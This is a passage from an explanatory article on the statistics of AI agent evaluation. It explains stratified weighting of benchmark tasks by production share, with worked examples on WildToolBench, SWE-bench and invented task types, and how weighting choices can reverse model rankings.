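Here $\rho$ is the agent's chance of solving a particular task, and $\tau^2$ measures how much that chance varies between tasks. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. How much this helps depends on the agent, and real agents fall between two extremes. If the agent always solves four of the ten tasks and never solves the other six, the second term is zero and repeating the tasks adds nothing. If it has a 40% chance on every task, 20 attempts at each of the ten are as good as one attempt at each of 200 tasks.

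### Weighting the parts

Once a builder has raised the share of deep tasks above their share in production, the plain average no longer estimates success in production. Suppose the builder replaces 500 random tasks with 300 ordinary ones and 200 deep ones, and the agent solves 80% of the ordinary tasks and 40% of the deep ones. It solves 320 of the 500, or 64%. In production, where only 2% of requests are deep, it would solve about 79%.

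A stratified estimate corrects this by multiplying the success rate for each type of task by that type's share of production, then adding the results:

$$\hat{S} = \sum_h W_h \hat{p}_h$$

Here $W_h$ is the production share of type $h$ and $\hat{p}_h$ is the agent's success rate on it. In the example, this gives 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 40% = 79.2%. The variance is the sum of $W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)/n_h$ over the types, where $n_h$ is the number of tasks of type $h$.

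| | 500 random tasks | 300 ordinary and 200 deep tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 79.2% | 64.0% |
| Weighted average | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Standard error, overall | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Standard error, deep tasks | 15.5 points | 3.5 points |

The builder loses half a point of precision on the overall score but measures deep tasks far better. The result for deep tasks should still be reported separately, because if the agent's success on them fell from 40% to zero, the weighted average would drop by only 0.8 points, and few readers would notice.

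Weights can also change which model comes first. On WildToolBench, Gemini 2.0 Thinking scores 61.0% on individual tasks and xLAM-2-70B, an open model specialised in tool use, scores 48.7%. Both scores are plain averages over four equally common task types. Suppose a company's traffic consists of 80% single-call tasks, 10% tasks with several calls, 5% that need clarification and 5% that need no tool. With these weights, xLAM-2-70B scores 59.9% and Gemini 56.7%, because xLAM-2-70B is better at single calls and Gemini's large lead on chat carries little weight. Yu's team could calculate the actual shares from Tencent's logs, and any other company could use its own.

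ShellBench has a similar problem. Its published score gives every task the same weight, even though Koc's team can count the queries in each group. The team can't release those statistics for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't calculate a weighted score.

Sampling by category can help even when the goal is only to save money. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) estimated agents' scores on whole benchmarks from 20% of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, choosing tasks by category gave an error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.0 for random choice. According to the same study, choosing difficult tasks may expose more failures without giving an accurate overall estimate. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) groups tasks by difficulty and weights each chosen task by its group's share of the benchmark. This estimates the score on the full benchmark, which matches success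 in production only if the benchmark has the same mix of tasks as production.

Builders should choose the categories before looking at the results, because with enough categories, some will look weak by chance. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used half of 80 τ-bench tasks to choose between ways of organising an agent, and the other half to check the choice. With one model, the winning method led by 3.75 points on the first half but had no lead on the second.

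### Tasks with no known production share

Weighting also requires the tasks of each type to resemble real requests of that type. Generated tasks can do this reasonably well. If 12% of a shop's requests are about late deliveries, a language model can write more such requests, and the builder can give the group a weight of 12%. The builder should still compare the generated requests with some real ones from the same group, for instance using SynAE's measures.

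As with the work missing from Harvest, weights can't make up for a type that has no tasks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Shopify's old agent succeeded on 80% of requests of every kind, while the new one succeeded on 80% of the kinds in the benchmark and 10% of the others. The two agents would tie on the benchmark. But if the other kinds made up 40% of traffic, the new agent's real success rate would be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%, which is 35% lower than the old agent's.

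Invented tasks have the opposite problem. A generator can produce the nine-call kettle replacement, but the builder can't learn from it how many customers will ask for one, so any weight would be a guess. Logs can set an upper limit. If none of $n$ randomly chosen requests is of a certain type, and $p$ is that type's share of all requests, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives a 95% upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$. After checking 10,000 requests without finding one, the builder can be fairly confident that the share is below 0.03%. But this limit applies only to how people use the current agent, and their requests may change as agents improve.

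If a benchmark averages invented tasks with sampled ones, the result depends on how many invented tasks the builder happened to generate. For example, if agent A solves 80% of sampled requests and 30% of invented deep ones, while agent B solves 78% and 55%, which agent scores higher overall depends on the proportion of each type.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 sampled and 10 invented tasks | 78.4% | 77.3% |
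| 300 sampled and 100 invented tasks | 67.5% | 72.3% |

Both rows compare the same two agents, but A wins the first comparison and B wins the second. With separate scores, a company can see that the two are almost equal on its current traffic and that B is much better at long chains, and then decide how much long chains matter to it.
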